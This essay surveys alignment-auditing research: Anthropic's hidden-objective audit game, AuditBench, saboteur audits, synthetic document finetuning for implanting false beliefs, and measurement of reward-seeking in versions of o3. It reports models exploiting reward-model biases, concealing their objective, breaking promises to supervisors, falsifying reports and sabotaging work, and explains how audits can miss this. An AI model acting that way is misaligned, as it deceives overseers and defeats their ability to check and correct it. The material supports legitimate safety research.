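Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that is trained to imitate human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot that had stored information about a mistake could use it to get a high score for an answer nobody wants.

Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes, which it calls biases. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on made-up documents that presented the biases as real and attributed them to an Oxford study that never took place. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later used the same documents to build a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. According to the documents, reward models do the following, among other things:

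- They score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
- They prefer Python code with variable names written `likeThis`, though programmers in that language usually write `like_this`.
- They prefer answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite teams.
- They mark down answers about health that tell the user to see a doctor.

Most of the biases would produce harmless oddities, but the last one would be harmful. One of its sample questions comes from someone with slurred speech and no feeling on one side of the face.

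Anthropic next trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five as a test. The model's training text had described these five, but the model had not been trained to exploit them. One was that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. The model wrote such rhymes more and more often as it was trained to exploit the other 47 biases. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the same model added one about 85% of the time when asked for a one-line poem.

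Another of the five was that answers touching on law should tell people to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number. When asked for the top law schools, the model named five schools and then changed the subject. Lindsey and colleagues had it continue from the end of the list 50 times. It told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% of the continuations and urged the user to vote, one of the trained habits, in 56%.

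The only link between law schools, chocolate and rhymes about rhymes is the model's belief that reward models rate them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

A further test used preferences that weren't in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. During training, Haiku became more inclined to follow a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and the gap grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama version showed only a small effect, so the evidence that the objective extends beyond the list is weaker than the evidence from the five biases.

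At first the model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores. Anthropic trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models give low scores to such disclosures, so hiding the objective would also help it score well.

### The blind audit

Anthropic gave all four teams the model, and gave three of them a sample of its training data as well. After an open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each team about one odd habit and asked it to explain the habit's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Anthropic then checked whether each team attributed the habits to errors in reward models and listed all 52. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

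Talking to the model revealed many odd behaviours but few reasons for them. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it might answer vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. When a team asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The teams also started its answer for it with a private note about what it should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

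The teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list there, or ask the model for everything it knew about reward-model biases. On the best team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that activated, and found one that responded most strongly to documents about the biases.

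Anthropic was astonished at first, because it seemed to have extracted something the model represented internally but wouldn't output. It then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query and doesn't involve the audited model. The search found the documents equally well, because both they and the sentence were about AI systems behaving badly.

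The autoencoder did better when the investigation started from one of the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Searching the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette returns more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases, and Anthropic showed, by switching them on and off, that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

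### The objective and the list

The objective fits in one sentence, but someone who knows only that sentence would never guess chocolate. Someone who knows all the habits can predict the chocolate but may have no idea what it is for. The table shows which behaviors each kind of knowledge would lead you to expect, though not necessarily every time:

| What you know | Chocolate in an omelette | 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | Following a new preference mentioned in the prompt |
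|---|---|---|---|
| The 47 trained habits | Yes | No | No |
| All 52 habits | Yes | Yes | No |
| The objective | No | No | Yes |
| The objective and the 52 supposed biases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A catalogue like GPTKB would list the 52 items as beliefs about reward models, not as habits. Knowing only the beliefs makes behavior harder to predict than knowing the habits, because a person could believe everything in the Oxford study and still leave chocolate out of omelettes.

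Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models that illustrate this. Both had trained on the same documents. One then learned from pairs of answers, a high-scoring one to prefer and a low-scoring one to avoid, while the other only imitated high-scoring answers. Both models exploited the trained biases more after this training, but the model trained on pairs also exploited the held-back biases more, while the imitator exploited them less. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that some examples in the imitation data taught the model not to exploit the held-back biases. If so, the models still differ in how they use their beliefs, and a list of those beliefs would probably look the same for both.

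The objective resembles MYCIN's interpreter, a short procedure that works on whatever the rule base contains. A defender of the algorithms-only view could count this in the view's favor, because the objective is compact and covers cases nobody has listed. But Chalmers counts a system's goals as part of the content that an explanation must include, and he is right to do so here, because a complete account of how Haiku looks up facts and moves them between layers could leave out reward models.

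Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism that roughly fits this division. In ordinary text, one feature responds almost only to the invented study and its biases. But it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the markers that format the text as a conversation, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris. The model seems to have attached the idea of reward-model biases to its role as an assistant, and the subject of the conversation then determines which bias it acts on. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. After the question about law schools, mentions of 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%, and appeals to vote from 56% to zero.

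The model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mainly because features for things like herbs now led directly to that word. Training had apparently built a shortcut for a habit the model practised often. The features for the biases still had some influence, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The objective therefore only partly explains a practised habit, and an engineer who removed the objective might still find chocolate in some recipes.

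### How much of the list the auditors needed

The auditors needed hardly any of the list to find the objective. They searched for something suspicious, found documents about reward models, and then knew what to ask for. A small catalogue of that subject gave them the rest, so they didn't have to collect 52 habits and work out what the habits had in common.

The catalogue was easy to make because it covered one subject and Anthropic had written everything there was to find. Giordano and Razniewski's runs also finished when they questioned a model only about ancient Babylon, whereas GPTKB's unrestricted runs didn't. The audit's rules required the full list, but an inspector who only had to decide whether to release the model could have stopped much earlier. To warn users about the health answers, though, she would have had to read at least the entry on them.

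The selective part was easy for less reassuring reasons. The teams knew that something was wrong, and Anthropic gave them an example. Most of them could also search the training data. Lillicrap and Kording argued that nobody can communicate a network's training data to another person, but the winners could search the data without having to absorb it. The team without the data had the model, which contained the same 52 beliefs, but couldn't extract them.

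Even a vague query about concerning behaviors found the documents because they discussed flaws in AI systems. The same query probably wouldn't have found a document that called a poisonous mushroom safe.

In two later experiments, researchers tried to get the information from the Llama version itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used several hundred models with known habits to train a small set of extra weights that makes such a model describe its own habit. They then added these weights to the Llama version and asked it 100 general questions. It described 16 of the 52 habits, including one that nobody had trained it in, compared with 2 without the extra weights. Its answers never mentioned its hidden objective of scoring well with reward models.

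An inspector reading those answers would learn roughly a third of the list but not the motive. However, Shenoy and colleagues had trained the extra weights on descriptions of habits, usually one per model, which may be why the answers didn't mention a motive.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, asked about one answer at a time. They also used extra weights, but switched them on only after the model had answered, so that a second, "honest" persona could review the answer. This persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the documents still flagged 46.1% of the answers that exploited a bias.

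The written reviews often named the bias involved, as in "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". This explanation gives the motive and the one belief that matters for that answer, and omits the other 51, as selective reading should. However, the percentages measure only how often the verdict was right, not how often the explanation was. When Dietz and colleagues switched the persona on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the biases and sometimes listed several.

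### Was the model built to be found out?

One fair objection is that this audit was designed to be winnable. Engineers had put the whole explanation into a small set of documents, and few real faults will be explained in writing. Anthropic makes the same point and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results.

Later research supports the objection in one important respect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behavior from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt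 counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the improvement came from the models that had learned from documents. With this tool, the agent succeeded on those models in 86.6% of attempts after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all after the stronger training.

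If a model has read a description of its behavior, it has something close to a stored fact about itself, which an auditor can try to retrieve. A model that has only practised the behavior may be more like MYCIN, whose plan of diagnosis shaped every consultation although no rule stated it. The difference is one of degree, because some models in *AuditBench* that learned from demonstrations also disclosed the behavior before they were trained to conceal it. With Shenoy and colleagues' extra weights, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behavior at least once. Still, Haiku learned its biases from documents, so it was probably one of the easier kinds of model to audit.

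Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little help on any group of models in *AuditBench*. That may be because the researchers used autoencoders made for the original Llama, whereas Anthropic had trained its own on data that included the documents. Yet Sheshadri and colleagues had applied an off-the-shelf autoencoder to the Llama version of the audit and found a feature that was active when the model cited populations, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama, that feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, so its label would have given an inspector no reason to be suspicious.

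Artificial training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. They used the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Careless training had damaged some of the others. So audit results from purpose-built models depend on how the models were trained, which can make a fault either easier or harder to find.

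### Audits without the training data

Anthropic's human auditors could do the audit only once, because afterwards they knew the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from Anthropic, describes AI agents that repeated the audit many times from the same starting point. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often stuck with its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Semantic search and interpretability tools mattered most. The researchers had used this audit while developing the agents, so these results may be too favourable.

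In 2026 Anthropic repeated the audit with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. *Natural language autoencoders* presents auditing as a natural use for them, because they can reveal information that a model has but leaves out of its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without access to the training data. This is an advance on the team that failed in 2025, but Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the agents succeeded only 12–15% of the time, which was four to five times as often as the alternatives. Dubach adds that anyone with the data could find the problem in seconds with a keyword search.

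Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether tools that read a model's activations could reveal knowledge the model was withholding, or detect when a hint had misled it or when it had made something up without saying so. The tools improved on every test early in their training, but later got worse on some. Bazzani and Mossing also developed changes that reduced the number of false claims in the tools' output.

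A confession is weak evidence if models without hidden objectives confess too. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a secret goal, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. The model answered four of them with false confessions, for example that it had a goal it wasn't meant to disclose. Similarly, Shenoy and colleagues' extra weights often made a model report habits that belonged instead to the models used to train those weights.

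Selective reading should suit secrets that are single facts. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that each hid one thing, such as a secret word or the user's gender. Many of the techniques the researchers tried made an auditor substantially more likely to uncover it. A disposition can be harder to identify. In an earlier game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, ten methods failed to reliably identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. When Shenoy and colleagues added their extra weights to two of these models, 33.0% of the answers mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models with other faults. That difference could lead an inspector to look more closely, but the answers didn't describe what the two models were doing.

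Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it carries out before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two that had no such training. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary. The researcher found this evidence by reading some of the conversations with the most worrying scores. None of the three saboteurs had been trained to hide what they were doing.

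## Implanting beliefs about what the grader wants

The model in Anthropic's audit had both false beliefs about reward models and a tendency to act on them, so its behavior didn't show how much each contributed. Separating them requires changing each one while keeping the other fixed. In 2026 researchers did roughly this with versions of o3, OpenAI's 2025 model. They had to give a model a false belief that it would act on, which is harder than getting it to repeat a false sentence.

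### How documents implant a belief

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means training a finished model further on invented documents that take a false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B, for example, that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The procedure has four steps:

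1. The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. A language model thinks of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then writes and revises them. One claim takes about 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each and costs about $80.
3. The researchers put a marker in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. A model with a false belief about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy.
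4. They train the model to predict the next word of all this text, as in its original training.

The documents have to be varied. When Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as with varied documents, but was much less likely to use it in related reasoning. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a model can recall a fact for one kind of question but not another.

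### Does the model believe it?

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, from plausible news stories to the absurd claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared training on documents with two other methods, a persuasive prompt and a direct edit of the weights.

To test whether a model used the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models usually applied the false claims, except the absurd ones, whether the claims came from documents or a prompt. Direct edits mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest. The earlier edit of the Eiffel Tower's location had worked better, but a change of city is simpler than a claim that takes several paragraphs to explain.

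The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only read a prompt often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model. More time to think made little difference. In one set of tests, a reasoning model changed its position in at most 10% of its answers.

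The researchers also examined the models' activations with probes, which are simple classifiers. A probe trained to tell ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But claims supplied in a prompt also passed this test, even though the models abandoned them under pressure, so passing it is weak evidence of belief.

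A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims. Probes trained to detect the false claims identified most of them, even when tested on claims not in their training data. They missed only some plausible claims about recent events. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the false claims. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary text does, and the probes may have detected that difference.

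The model that had learned the false law of gravity, one of the absurd claims, used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of earlier work on the method, argues that language models don't have crisp, easily checked beliefs, only a collection of tendencies that resemble belief. If so, an entry for gravity in a catalogue of the model's facts would correctly predict its answers to one of these kinds of question but not the other.

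### Two opposite beliefs about the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell these two tendencies apart by watching the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. To measure it, they change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes to match.

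The researchers first tried implanting one belief at a time, which didn't work. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts writing them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading about an invented EU regulation on code, it reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, so it followed the regulation.

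They therefore implanted two opposite preferences at once. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants list comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account on OpenAI's blog, defines the grader gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

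Here $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $\neg f$ its opposite, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users gets a negative gap. When averaging over many tests, the team measures the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

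The features were three matters of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop at them. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the EU, which was included as a control because it should matter least to a model writing code. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference on each feature. The team matched the documents for length and tone, and checked that they described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate that behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues had shown this risk in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, where documents merely discussing a model's tendency to cheat for a high score could make it cheat more or less.

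To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each copy had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did.

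The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

### Later versions of o3

The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. With six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, each version needed 36 separately trained copies. The copies then took 14 coding tests.

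Averaged over these tests, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and the EU each had an estimated probability of almost 100% of having grown from the earliest version to the latest. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, though at least one probably grew too. But on a test that combines coding with ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

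A further experiment tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needs a certain tool, but to get the necessary permission it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The team trained copies of the earliest and latest versions to believe either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. They then counted how often each copy broke the promise:

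| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second in the early version, and roughly 70 times as high in the late version. The late version broke the promise about as often under the first belief as it had before reading any documents, so that belief changed little, while the second made it mostly honest. A similar test, in which the model decides whether to falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small difference in the early version and a large one in the late version.

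Better recall of the documents, rather than more eagerness to please the grader, may explain part of the late version's change, but the team concludes that it can't explain all of it. When asked directly, all four versions nearly always knew which coding style the grader preferred. The late version did mention the implanted preferences more often while it worked. On ten of the coding tests, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. When the team counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's advantage still grew, but few answers from the early version were left to compare.

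### Disposition and belief

Imagine two models that always follow one party, the first the grader and the second the leadership. On the promise test they would behave like this:

| Disposition | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the grader rewards | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Does what the leadership wants | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |

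In both rows, the disposition stays the same, but the action changes with the belief. Someone who knows only that a model does what the grader rewards can't predict whether it will keep its word. This supports the content view, as does the example of MYCIN, whose advice changed when its rules were replaced even though its interpreter stayed the same.

The two models in each column have the same belief but different dispositions, and again they act differently. A list of everything they believe about the grader and the leadership would be identical for both. If all four combinations are equally common, you can't predict the action better than chance from the belief or the disposition alone, but you can predict it every time from both.

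The results for the real versions of o3 are less tidy but show the same dependence. The late version broke its promise 47 points more often than the early one under the first belief, and 15 points less often under the second. So whether further training made o3 more or less honest on this test depends on what it believed about the grader. Comparing versions is less clean than comparing beliefs, because training also changed o3's abilities. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b is another example of the same documents affecting models differently depending on their training.

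A defender of the algorithms-only view could say that the disposition is the algorithm and the belief is its input. Højmark and colleagues also supplied the preferences as a literal input by stating them in the prompt. Both versions shifted towards the grader, but the late version shifted no more than the early one, and often less. In a few cases, a model recognised the conflict as a test and deliberately chose against the grader.

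The late version was also generally worse at following instructions in a prompt, which may partly explain this. Still, a claim in the prompt evidently affects a model differently from the same claim learned from documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even training models specifically to accept claims from a prompt produced beliefs too weak to withstand a long argument. A stored belief is therefore not much like the calculator's input, which has the same effect however it gets there.

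The defender also claims that the disposition is an algorithm. As with Haiku's objective, the objection is that a complete account of how o3 retrieves facts could still leave out whether o3 cares what the grader likes.

A model's disposition can also distort a list of its beliefs. The team asked the model trained to please the leadership what the EU and the leadership each preferred. It was right about the leadership almost every time, but about the EU only 27% of the time. When trained on the EU documents alone, it was right about the EU every time, so the errors didn't come from the documents.

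In a repeat of the first test, the model correctly recalled both preferences in its reasoning for 18% of the answers about the EU, but gave the leadership's preference to please them. In another 33%, it attributed the leadership's preference to the EU. The same problem could presumably affect GPTKB's method of asking a model for facts, and the resulting errors would look like false beliefs.

### Implanted beliefs may be unusual

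Beliefs from invented documents may not work like those a model picks up in ordinary training. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues' models could describe what the grader wanted but often ignored it when writing code. The team therefore left out the marker and the web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used to keep implanted claims from coming up too often. This made the beliefs more likely to affect behavior, and probably more prominent than an ordinary belief about the grader. The models don't seem to have detected that the preferences were invented. The team found no sign of such suspicion in about 21,000 answers from versions of o3, although a model could suspect this without writing it down.

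*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more serious difference. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing someone or framing a colleague. Telling them in the prompt during that training that cheating is acceptable prevents this, apparently because they no longer connect cheating with being bad. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to expose faults in tests.

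The implanted belief seemed to take hold. It passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and the model spoke well of cheating, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Jose and Stastny then trained the model on problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat. But the documents had made its misbehavior worse. Models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on Jose and Stastny's scale of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't.

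In a second experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more reliably than override an old one. The coding preferences in Højmark and colleagues' study were mostly new, and the team tested behavior without further training, so the failure in the first experiment doesn't directly undermine their results. But it shows that a belief can look normal in every conversation and still have an unexpected effect on what the model learns next. A catalogue that recorded only the belief's content would not reveal this effect.

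### Facts that matter and facts that don't

The researchers changed one or two beliefs that they expected to matter, so the experiments don't show that every stored fact affects behavior, or that anyone has to read them all. To predict whether the late version of o3 will keep its promise, you need to know what it thinks the grader rewards, but not what it thinks about cakes. Selective reading works here because Højmark and colleagues already had a theory about what o3 was trying to do, and they used it to choose which belief to change.

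Without such a theory, it can be hard to see which facts matter. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed how it wrote code because of an invented European rule about lists. It connected the two on its own, though they seem unrelated and the researchers had included the EU because they expected it to matter least. An inspector who looked only for the model's beliefs about the leadership, and didn't read its reasoning, could have missed the rule that explained its behavior.
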